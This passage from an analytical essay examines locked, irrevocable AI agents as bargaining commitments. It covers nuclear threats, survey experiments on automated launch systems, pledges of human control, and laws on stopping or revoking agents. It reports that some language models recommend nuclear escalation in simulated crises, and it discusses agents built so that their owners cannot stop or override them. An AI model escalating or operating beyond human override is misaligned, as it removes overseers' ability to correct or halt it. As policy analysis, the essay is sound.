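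Leaders have found partial substitutes, such as making threats in public. Suppose a president threatens to fight for an island. Winning it would benefit her by 10, but fighting would harm her by 25, so a rival who knows this will ignore her. If she makes the threat on television, and the voters' punishment for retreating would harm her by 20, then fighting leaves her 15 worse off and retreating leaves her 20 worse off, so she would fight. The voters act as the third party in Schelling's bet, and the rival cannot easily pay millions of them to release her.

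The political scientist James Fearon (1997) called this tying hands. He contrasted it with sinking costs, such as sending troops to the border. The troops cost money whether or not the president later fights, so sending them shows that she cares about the island but doesn't change what she would lose by retreating. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

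*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, cites survey experiments in which Americans punished leaders for failing to carry out explicit nuclear threats but not ambiguous ones. Leaders tend to avoid explicit threats because they want to keep their options open.

Requiring a legislature's approval also ties a negotiator's hands. Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiators as playing two games at once, one with the foreign government and one at home, where only some agreements can win approval. Suppose a trade deal would create a surplus of 100. A negotiator whose parliament will plainly reject a share below 60 can credibly insist on 60. If both parliaments insist on 60, the talks fail. A negotiator may also misjudge parliament and sign a treaty that it refuses to ratify.

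A trade negotiator can already point to parliament as a limit on concessions, so a locked AI agent would add little. The agent's limit would also be less believable, because the government owns the agent and could change the limit overnight, whereas it may be unable to change parliament's mind at all. Governments are therefore probably under less pressure to use irrevocable agents in trade talks than the absence of a court would suggest.

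### AI as an adviser

The publicly known uses of AI in ordinary diplomacy are modest. The US State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, for example, helps staff draft and summarise documents. Such a tool might make a negotiator better informed, but it cannot commit her to a position, because she can ignore its advice and her government still decides what to sign.

Armed forces are bringing AI closer to military decisions. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, and command and control among the uses that could bring military advantages. It also mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. The danger was that people might believe the report, although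 they were free to reject it.

Letting people overrule a machine protects nobody if they stop doing it. Time pressure could worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that wartime commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries.

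An army that relies on its software in this way may become harder to stop, but it gains no bargaining power unless its rival knows about this reliance. By contrast, a leader who makes a deliberate threat wants the rival to know that nobody will intervene.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, is the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear threat. It entered service in the Soviet Union in 1985 and kept humans in the launch process, though people often call it a doomsday machine.

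As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, someone first had to turn the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

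A person had to activate Perimeter, which could then automatically transfer authority from that person to an official in a bunker. This resembles the limit that Schelling's board of directors imposed on its buyer, because an enemy who had killed the Soviet leaders could no longer bargain with them. But no missile would fly unless the official acted, and the official could have refused.

The requirement for an actual explosion was also a safeguard against false alarms. On September 26, 1983, before Perimeter entered service, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. A machine that launched on that warning would have started a nuclear war, but Perimeter would not have launched because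 its sensors would have detected no explosion.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy any more than the hidden device in *Dr. Strangelove* could. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed people familiar with the system, argued in 2009 that it was meant instead to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who fears that an enemy strike will kill him before he can respond has a reason to launch at the first warning. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

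If that explanation is right, Perimeter is poor evidence that states automate weapons to win disputes. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, and would mainly have affected behaviour in Moscow. The United States had the same worry, and presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed military commanders to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI-based equivalent of Perimeter, because newer missiles leave less time to respond. Very few scholars support letting a machine decide to launch.

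### Russia, Estonia and 117 members of parliament

A state could also use automation to take something from a rival. Many scholars doubt that nuclear threats work for this purpose, whoever controls the weapons. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded in 2017 that nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes a state would risk retaliation for a conquest. Those who share their view cite Pakistan's 1999 incursion into Indian-controlled Kashmir as a failed attempt to make a nuclear-armed rival accept a seizure of territory.

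This objection might not apply to an automated threat, because a computer doesn't take the consequences of retaliation into account unless it is programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore predicted that people would find an automated threat more believable than the same threat under human control, and would be more willing to give in to it. They tested these predictions with survey experiments in the United Kingdom, and registered them in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

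Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia is a NATO member, so the United Kingdom would have a treaty commitment to help defend it. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft, but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries as soon as NATO did so.

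In one version of the explicit threat, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed in both versions that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version that the system was on.

Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it. The first survey, in September 2023, was of 800 members of the public. After the ambiguous threat, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54% to 45%.

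These results show that explicit threats had an effect, but only the difference between the two explicit versions is due to automation. In this first survey, automation raised the average estimate of the chance of a launch by 12.3 percentage points and the share of people strongly opposed to crossing the line from 10.9% to 20%.

But the automated version in that survey was unusually forceful, telling respondents that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. They removed that statement, since a real system might well have an override, along with the matching statement that Putin would decide. In October 2024, they used this milder wording in a survey of 117 members of parliament (MPs), each of whom saw both explicit threats in random order.

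| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to back down | Belief in an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher | Over 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |

The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control. As predicted, people in the first sample found the automated threat more believable and were more willing to give in to it. People in the second sample also found it more believable but were not significantly more willing to give in. MPs thought a nuclear launch was about equally likely whether Putin would decide (38.5% on average) or a machine would (39.1%), but about 9 percentage points fewer of them supported crossing the line when the threat was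 automated.

MPs backed down without finding the locked threat more believable, which doesn't fit well with the theory that locking a threat works by making it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, because nobody can reason with a computer, and so became more cautious about the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by blaming an unprecedented machine. Under either explanation, a novel and frightening system might have the same effect even if Putin could switch it off.

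The size of the effect on MPs also depends on the measure. On a seven-point scale, MPs' opposition to crossing the line was 0.18 points higher after the automated threat than after the threat under Putin's control, with a p-value of about 0.04, close to the usual cut-off for significance. It was 0.56 points higher than after the ambiguous threat, but 0.39 of those points came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without automation. Automation mattered more for the share of MPs who supported crossing the line, which was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one. Automation accounted for about 9 of those points.

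The scenario also removed the hardest problem for a state making such a threat, which is proving that the threat is real. Respondents learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the system was on. In a real crisis, those agencies might find an order to the army but be unable to tell whether a programmer had left a hidden way to cancel the launch. The experiment also measured what people expected to support in an imagined crisis where only one side had an automated weapon.

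### Backlash and accidents

In the public samples, explicit threats made people see Russia as more threatening. They also made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to support nuclear disarmament. A government that makes such threats could therefore win one confrontation but face a better-armed rival in the next.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to worsen this backlash, but it did not do so significantly in their first survey. Fear of Russia was already high after any explicit threat, so it had little room to rise. The backlash is therefore a good reason for leaders to avoid nuclear threats in general, but a much weaker reason to keep a person in control once they have decided to make one.

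Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely than one under human control to launch by mistake, even if NATO never crossed the line. MPs' average estimates were 26.3% under human control and 28.2% with automation, which was not a significant difference. They may have assumed that a government would test such a system thoroughly before relying on it.

That assumption may be wrong, because there is no large body of data on real nuclear wars to train or test a system on, and programmers can build their own prejudices into it. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and fed it mainly information that confirmed existing Soviet fears. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

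An attacker could also interfere with the system. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics, and gave some groups a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command network. Many used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. A state that locks its weapons to make a threat more believable may therefore give its rival a reason to strike the command system first.

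### How much certainty a threat needs

A threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. Schelling illustrated this with two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other will not believe him, because both would die. But the first climber can step closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it is the basis of nuclear brinkmanship.

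Suppose the allies value defending Estonia at 10 and avoiding a nuclear strike at 100. They should back down once they put the chance of a strike above 10%, so a machine that is certain to launch will not persuade them any better than one they expect to launch 20% of the time. The MPs' average estimate of nearly 40% would be far above this threshold whether or not the threat was automated. If the allies valued avoiding a strike at only 25, the threshold would be 40%, and a slightly more believable threat could change the outcome.

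The state that makes the threat has a strong reason not to make a launch certain. Suppose a nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad for it as success would be good. If its machine is sure to launch when the allies cross the line, turning it on is worthwhile only if the chance that they cross is below about 0.1%. If the machine has a 10% chance of launching, the limit rises to about 1%. Both limits are far below the 45% of respondents in the first survey who still supported crossing the line after an explicit threat. A public survey does not predict what an alliance would do, but it suggests that a leader could not be nearly certain of success.

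The risk of accidental war tightens the limit further. Suppose, generously, that automation made the allies 9 percentage points more likely to back down, the size of its effect on MPs' support. With the same costs, that advantage would justify an added risk of accidental war of less than one in 11,000. Counting the danger that the allies cross the line would lower that figure.

A leader who keeps the final decision can let a rival cross the line and lose only her reputation. She may therefore most want a system that looks automatic but has a secret override. This would put her in the position of the flexible agent in Abreu and Gul's model, which does best when others believe it might be obstinate. But rivals know she would prefer this arrangement, so they have a reason to doubt any system she shows them.

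The target of such a threat can respond with a commitment of its own. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments could announce in advance that they will not back down, while acknowledging the risk of escalation. If the other side has already turned on its machine, such an announcement may leave nobody able to prevent a conflict.

### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines how AI systems behave by having leading language models make the consequential decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Survey experiments cannot show this, because they test how people react to AI weapons. Payne had argued in 2021 that machines lack the bodily and emotional basis of human strategic judgement, which could make their decisions better in some ways and worse in others.

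War on the Rocks reports research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. An AI adviser with this tendency could push a government towards escalation even if the government kept full control of its weapons.

Simulations have serious limits as evidence about real crises. A simulated launch kills nobody and has no electoral consequences, and a model may escalate because it is continuing the exercise like a story. Its choices can depend on how the researcher describes the options, and may change in the next version. Real leaders also consult officials who can object, delay or resign. Researchers have no comparable record of AI handling real nuclear crises, so they cannot easily check whether models would behave the same way in one.

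A model that escalates in every game is also tough rather than committed, because it can still stop at any turn. To learn whether automation brings bargaining power, researchers would have to tell one player, chosen at random, that its opponent's response was automatic, and compare how often informed and uninformed players backed down. They would also need to test human players, because governments are likely to face human leaders for some time, and people might yield to an automatic response more or less readily than models do.

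### Pledges of human control

Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States among the governments that have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Their list does not include Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

At a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the UK and the US jointly promised to maintain human control of the actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which covers more than the final order. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording would allow AI to analyse warnings and recommend a launch, provided that a person decided.

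In December 2024, the US Congress added to a defence law a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring deliberate human action to carry out a president's nuclear order. A later Congress can change this law. In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but its resolutions do not bind member states.

| Commitment | What it covers | Form |
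|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Actions critical to a decision on nuclear use | Joint political statement |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement after a meeting |
| US Congress, December 2024 | Carrying out a president's nuclear order | Policy statement in a law |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Non-binding resolution |
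| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Separate national accounts |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions that use AI | An American official's spoken account |

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, when Xi visited the White House, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements. Both governments described the same two steps, though Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue". The Chinese account of the meeting also affirmed that people must keep AI under their control.

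Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 11 that the US and China were still setting up the channel. He expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

The promise of human involvement in military uses of AI is the most far-reaching and the least documented. Bessent said on November 20, after Donald Trump had met Xi in Shenzhen, that the two presidents had agreed to it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing its scope in different ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions that SI makes", then of "major military actions", and later said that nobody should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA points out that the agreement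 appears in no written statement from the talks.

These differences matter because "involved" could mean very little. A leader who turned on an automatic launch system a week before a crisis would be involved in any launch that followed, as would the people who activated Perimeter and sat in its bunker. A rule meant to exclude irrevocable weapons would have to require that a person could stop the launch up to the last possible moment, and the reported wording does not require this.

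Russia joined China and the United States in Shenzhen for a separate summit on November 19, where the three presidents issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The three countries reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI or human control of launches. They set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

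### Whether anyone could see a breach

None of these commitments allows foreign inspectors into a nuclear command centre. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether a person or a program would give the order to fire. War on the Rocks notes that the US–China talks include no means of verification or enforcement. Formal arms control for AI would be difficult, partly because it has so many civilian uses and neither side wants to reveal its capabilities. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

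Yet the breach that would bring the most bargaining power is the easiest to notice, because a state that automated its weapons to frighten a rival would have to tell the rival, and so admit that it had broken its promise. It could escape detection by keeping the system secret, but then it would gain no bargaining power. A pledge can therefore discourage coercion even without inspectors, because the threat depends on an announcement that would do the state diplomatic harm. It does much less against a hidden system like Perimeter, whose purpose is to guarantee retaliation.

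The severity of those consequences is uncertain. Other governments might impose sanctions or build more weapons, but a leader willing to threaten a nuclear strike over Estonia has already accepted a great deal of condemnation. A state that never made the pledge would not face the consequences of breaking it.

The channel for reporting incidents could also help states avoid miscalculation. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it for this purpose during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks. But such arrangements are voluntary and easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

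A hotline also depends on officials being able to override their own systems. If a Chinese system attacks an American network by mistake, an official in Beijing can call Washington, explain the error and order the system to stop. If the system is irrevocable, the official can still explain, but the attack will continue, and the Americans will have to decide whether to believe that nobody in Beijing can stop it.

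## Laws on revocable agents and fixed offers

Firms, unlike governments, are subject to courts. A judge could order a host to shut down a stubborn agent, refuse to enforce the deposit that keeps its owner from conceding, or make the owner pay damages for a sale the agent prevented. Whether a judge would do any of this depends mostly on rules that predate AI agents.

A rule's ability to slow a rush towards stubborn agents depends partly on whether it binds both sides of a negotiation, whether anyone can see a breach, and whether a firm loses by complying if others don't.

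A rule that binds only one side shifts surplus to the other. If the law barred buyers of the machine from using committed agents but let sellers use them, sellers could lock their agents at a price of 280, and buyers would get 20 each instead of 50.

The other side in a negotiation is a natural witness to a breach, because a lock brings its owner nothing unless the other side knows about it. But the witness has to prove that the agent could not concede, and a locked agent's refusal looks much like an ordinary one. The harder this is to prove, the larger the penalty must be. Locking an agent against a flexible counterpart brings 80 instead of 50, a gain of 30, so if a regulator catches one lock in four, the penalty must exceed 120 to deter locking.

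How much a firm loses by being the only one to comply depends on the market. Where 60% of agents are committed and demand 80, committed and flexible agents both average 32, so a firm loses nothing by staying flexible. Where both sides race to commit first and half of these races end in impasse, each side averages 25. A firm that obeyed the law while its counterpart raced would get 20.

### General Electric's "fair, firm offer"

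In *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), the Second Circuit, an American appeals court, judged a company that had made it hard for itself to back down. According to the opinion, General Electric (GE) gave in to a strike in 1946 and later called the settlement a "debacle". A vice president, Lemuel Boulware, then urged a new approach to wage talks, which became known as Boulwarism. GE asked its local managers what employees wanted, worked out the cost, and put together one complete offer. It then sold the offer to its employees and the public with the methods it used to sell its products. GE would correct the offer if the union pointed out a fact it had missed, but would not change it merely because the union disagreed.

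Publicity made it embarrassing for GE to retreat from an offer. Retreat was also expensive because GE promised the same terms to every union and to nonunion employees. In 1960 its largest union, the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, represented about 70,000 of its 250,000 employees. A benefit conceded to this union could therefore cost GE up to three and a half times as much once every employee received it. Schelling had described how a union that bargains with many plants gains strength in the same way.

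GE showed the union its offer on August 29, 1960, and refused to hold back its publicity while the union suggested changes. A typical employee at some of the larger plants received more than 100 written messages from the company in September and October. GE would not reveal what its proposals cost. When the union asked how many people would have benefited from one proposal, the chief negotiator, Philip Moore, answered, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent."

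Four days before the strike, a union negotiator suggested moving money within the offer from wages to unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to GE. Moore replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The union went on strike on October 2 and accepted GE's terms on October 22.

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, ruled in 1964 that GE had bargained in bad faith. Five years later the Second Circuit upheld the ruling by two votes to one. It agreed that GE had broken the law by withholding information, by bypassing the national negotiators to approach local union branches, and by presenting an insurance plan as take-it-or-leave-it. It also found fault with the strategy as a whole, holding that an employer may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with "a widely publicized stance of unbending firmness" that leaves the employer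 unable to change position.

Judge Irving Kaufman, who wrote the main opinion, said that an employer who goes on a long vacation and leaves his negotiator with "instructions not to budge" is no different from one who stays and gives the same order every day. By this reasoning, a company could not escape its duty by sending a locked AI agent to wage talks and cutting off contact with it.

The court did not require haggling or concessions, and it allowed employers to make their best offer first. An employer may hold firm at a 3% rise because it expects the union to accept, but it may not make itself unable to agree to 4%. This distinction is very similar to the one between a tough agent and a committed agent.

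Where that line falls in practice is less clear. Judge Waterman, who agreed with Kaufman, thought GE was entitled to stand by its offer but erred by advertising firmness as a policy in itself. Judge Henry Friendly, who dissented on this point, denied that GE had left itself unable to change its offer. He listed changes it had made during the talks, including offering more vacation in exchange for part of a later wage increase and removing an unpopular insurance exclusion. The majority considered most of these changes minor.

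Friendly also pointed to unions that win a good contract from one employer and announce that they will accept no less from the next. These unions commit themselves as firmly as GE did, and nobody had thought this illegal. His objection is hard to answer because a reputation for consistency can commit a bargainer as firmly as an advertising campaign can, and a court can hardly prohibit bargainers from being consistent.

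The duty to bargain in good faith binds unions as well as employers, and GE's publicity made its conduct easy to see, but enforcement was weak. The Board's examiner heard evidence on dozens of days, and the court ruled nine years after the strike, when GE and the union had already signed two more contracts. At 5% interest, a penalty of 100 due in nine years is worth about 64 today. GE faced an order to bargain properly in future and to take back strikers it had replaced. An employer that complied immediately could therefore have lost several years of bargaining advantage to employers that waited for a ruling.

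An AI agent's settings and logs might shorten such a case. An examiner could read the agent's wage limit and check who had been able to change it, instead of inferring the company's intentions from speeches and letters.

### Why ordinary buyers have no such duty

GE's duty came from the National Labor Relations Act, which covers employers and unions. Congress passed the law partly to prevent strikes, and it makes a union the only representative of the employees in its group. No comparable statute covers the buyer and seller of a machine, who can usually deal with someone else.

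General contract law leaves negotiators largely free to be stubborn. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a business had promised prospective buyers to stop dealing with anyone else. The buyers argued that this promise implied a duty to negotiate in good faith. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to enforce such a duty because each party may pursue its own interests and walk away. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for most sales of goods, requires good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, but not in negotiating it.

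French and German law already require good faith during negotiations. A party that keeps talks going without any intention of making a deal may have to compensate the other for wasted costs. But a buyer who openly says she will pay 220 and no more does intend to make a deal, so she would break this rule only if she misled the seller in some other way.

Labour law is also stricter about bluffing than commercial law. The Second Circuit relied on a 1956 Supreme Court decision requiring an employer who says it cannot afford a raise to offer some proof if the union asks. In commercial talks, courts generally tolerate a buyer who says that 220 is her limit when she would pay 300. A claim that her software cannot pay more than 220 is closer to a statement of fact. If it is false and the seller relies on it, he may be able to undo the sale or claim damages.

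This could increase the incentive to use real locks. Once buyers can be sued for falsely claiming to have a lock, fewer will do it, and sellers will have more reason to believe buyers who say they have one.

### Taking back an agent's authority

In common-law countries, including England and the United States, a principal can normally revoke a human agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. The principal may owe the agent damages for breaking the promise, but the agent can no longer act in the principal's name. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in *Bailey v Angove's* (2016), where an Australian winemaker had ended its insolvent English agent's authority to collect money from customers. The court rejected the liquidators' argument that the agent needed this authority to secure its commission.

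The buyer of the machine therefore cannot make a human agent irrevocable just by saying so in a contract. This rule does well on all three questions because it covers both sides, a revocation takes effect without an inspector, and nobody loses by obeying the rule.

The right to revoke an agent's authority does little against software. A program is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and it can hold the buyer to a price limit without any legal authority. She can tell the seller that the program no longer represents her and offer him 250 herself. But if the program holds her deposit of 100 and destroys it when she pays more than 210, her right to revoke will not save the deposit.

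The common law usually lets a principal revoke an agent's authority, but it makes an exception for authority given as security. A borrower might authorise a bank to sell her machine if she doesn't repay her loan. She cannot cancel this authority while she owes the money, because the bank relied on it when it made the loan.

A seller could gain bargaining power from such an arrangement. Suppose he owes a bank 280 and has pledged the machine as security. No buyer can get clear ownership until the bank gives up its claim, so the seller cannot accept 250 unless he finds the other 30 elsewhere. But the buyer can now negotiate with the bank, which may prefer 250 to a long wait for a borrower who cannot pay. Schelling found the same weakness in his bet, which the other side could pay the third party to cancel. The exception also requires a real debt or property interest, which a company that operates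 AI agents could hold but an AI agent could not.

### Binding offers and side contracts

An offer is much easier to make legally irrevocable than an agent's authority. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant who promises in a signed document to keep an offer open cannot withdraw it for the stated period, up to three months, even if the other side gave nothing in return. The UN convention on international sales of goods also recognises irrevocable offers. Under English law, a promise to keep an offer open is usually binding only if the other side gives something in return or the promise is in a deed.

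These rules hold a party to its offer, but they don't stop it from making another that is better for the other side. A buyer who makes an irrevocable offer of 210 has to pay 210 if the seller accepts in time, but an hour later she can still raise her offer to 250. To bind herself not to pay 250, she needs a contract with someone other than the seller.

Sellers can make such a contract through a most-favoured-customer clause, which promises existing customers a refund if anyone else gets a lower price. Suppose a seller has sold 20 machines at 280 with this clause. If he sells the next one at 250, he gains 50 on that sale but owes 600 in refunds, so buyers can easily believe him when he refuses to lower the price. Courts generally enforce the clause, although competition authorities sometimes object because it discourages discounts.

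A buyer's promise to forfeit 100 if she pays more than 210 is harder to enforce. English courts do not enforce a sum payable for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest, and a stranger who collects the 100 has no obvious interest in what she pays for a machine. Careful drafting may avoid this rule by making the payment a condition of the contract instead of a penalty for breaking it. A program that destroys the deposit avoids the rule because no one needs a court to enforce the forfeit.

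### Article 36 and smart contracts

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires some programs of this kind to have a way to end or interrupt them safely. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article applies to vendors of applications that use smart contracts and to businesses that deploy them for others to carry out data-sharing agreements. These vendors and businesses must also build in secure access controls, keep records, and match the code to the underlying agreement.

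Article 36 would not cover the buyer's deposit, because she is buying a machine, not data, and set up the program for herself. Her program also protects a bargaining position before any agreement exists, whereas Article 36 covers code that carries out an agreement. The article would cover a factory that sold its sensor data through a vendor's smart contract, but the mechanism would serve to stop a faulty transaction after the parties had settled the price.

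The EU may soon remove even this rule. The European Commission proposed deleting it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU law on data and technology. The Council of the EU's compromise draft of May 29, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the deletion. Its reasons included a lack of technical standards and uncertainty about how vendors should prove compliance. It also warned that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can alter.

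The member states agreed on their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from November 10, still describes a negotiating position. Article 36 remains law until the Council and Parliament adopt a final text.

Deleting the rule would not change much for procurement, which it never covered. But the objection about blockchains would apply equally to a wider rule that did cover it. The same feature that makes a smart contract useful as a commitment makes a compulsory stop mechanism hard to build. Vendors who added one voluntarily while their competitors did not might lose customers who want a program that nobody can stop.

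### Deals that no person has reviewed

Procurement agents fall much more clearly within the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one covers contracts that automated systems, including those that use AI, form or perform. It provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, and that a system's actions count as those of whoever uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

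The model law also limits how far one party can exploit the other's malfunctioning agent. A party cannot rely on an agent's action if it knew, or should have known, that the agent's user could not reasonably have expected that action. Suppose the agent that misread its instructions offers 150 for a spare part worth 100 to its user. A seller who knows that such parts never sell for more than 100 might be unable to hold the user to the deal. If such parts sometimes sell for 150, the user probably has to pay.

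*Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows what can happen without such a provision. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading firm's program sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract with the firm, because its terms made completed orders irreversible. The majority considered what the firm's programmer knew when he wrote the program and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. A platform that overrides an agent may therefore owe damages.

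Nothing in the model law discourages a buyer from locking her agent at 220. The law governs contracts that agents make, and refusing a price above 220 does not form a contract. It may even make it easier for firms to leave agents unsupervised, because it assures sellers that they can enforce the agents' deals.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires designers to build these systems so that people can monitor them, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Whether a negotiating agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it negotiates about.

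| What the agent does | Covered by Article 14? |
|---|---|
| Buys machines or parts from other firms | No |
| Negotiates the price of ordinary goods with consumers | No |
| Decides an applicant's pay and terms of employment | Probably |
| Prices an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Serves only military or national security purposes | No, the Act excludes it |

A power company's purchasing agent would not normally count either, because the Act's category for critical infrastructure covers only safety components. So, as in the GE case, the law offers the most protection when the other side is an employee.

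Even these duties do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a May deal to change the Act, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval in June. The duties for listed high-risk uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys start on August 2, 2028, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*.

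Extending Article 14 to procurement would reduce the harm from agents' errors more than it would reduce their stubbornness. A buyer with a stop button can prevent her agent from overpaying by another 50 on each part. But if the agent refuses to pay more than 220 for a machine, stopping it does not get her the machine. If she would still lose a deposit by buying it herself at 250, the seller has as much reason to give in as before. To remove the bargaining advantage, a law would have to guarantee that the owner can concede as well as stop the agent.

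Such a guarantee would probably have to apply to both sides from the same date. If sellers gave up the power to concede while a buyer kept it, every seller could press that flexible buyer for 80.

### Dominant buyers who refuse to bargain

A firm with enough market power can be stubborn without any lock, and competition law mostly allows this. In *Kartell v. Blue Shield* (1984), an American appeals court allowed a large health insurer to insist that doctors accept its payment as full payment and charge patients nothing extra. The court treated this as a buyer bargaining over price, which is lawful even for a powerful buyer. EU law is stricter in principle, because it forbids dominant firms from imposing unfair purchase prices. But regulators would have to show that the price was unfair, and an agent's refusal to change its offer does not prove this.

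Competition law would apply if rival buyers agreed to lock their agents at the same price, since that would be a buyers' cartel. It might also hamper a useful agreement among competing manufacturers not to use committed agents, which each might otherwise adopt for fear of being the only flexible one. Their lawyers would have to consider whether this was an illegal agreement about how they negotiate prices. A legislature can impose the same restraint on all of them without that risk.

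Rules on unfair trading protect small suppliers more directly, but rarely on price. A 2019 EU directive on food and farm products bars larger buyers from taking more than 30 days to pay for perishable goods, cancelling orders at short notice, or retaliating against suppliers who complain. It doesn't oblige a supermarket to consider a counteroffer. The directive binds only buyers, but that limit matters less here because a small farm could seldom make a supermarket chain give way by locking its own agent.

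Suppliers may be afraid to report their main customer for paying late, so the directive lets them ask authorities to keep their identity confidential. A complaint that an agent refused to bargain would be harder to keep anonymous, because the details of the offers could identify the supplier.

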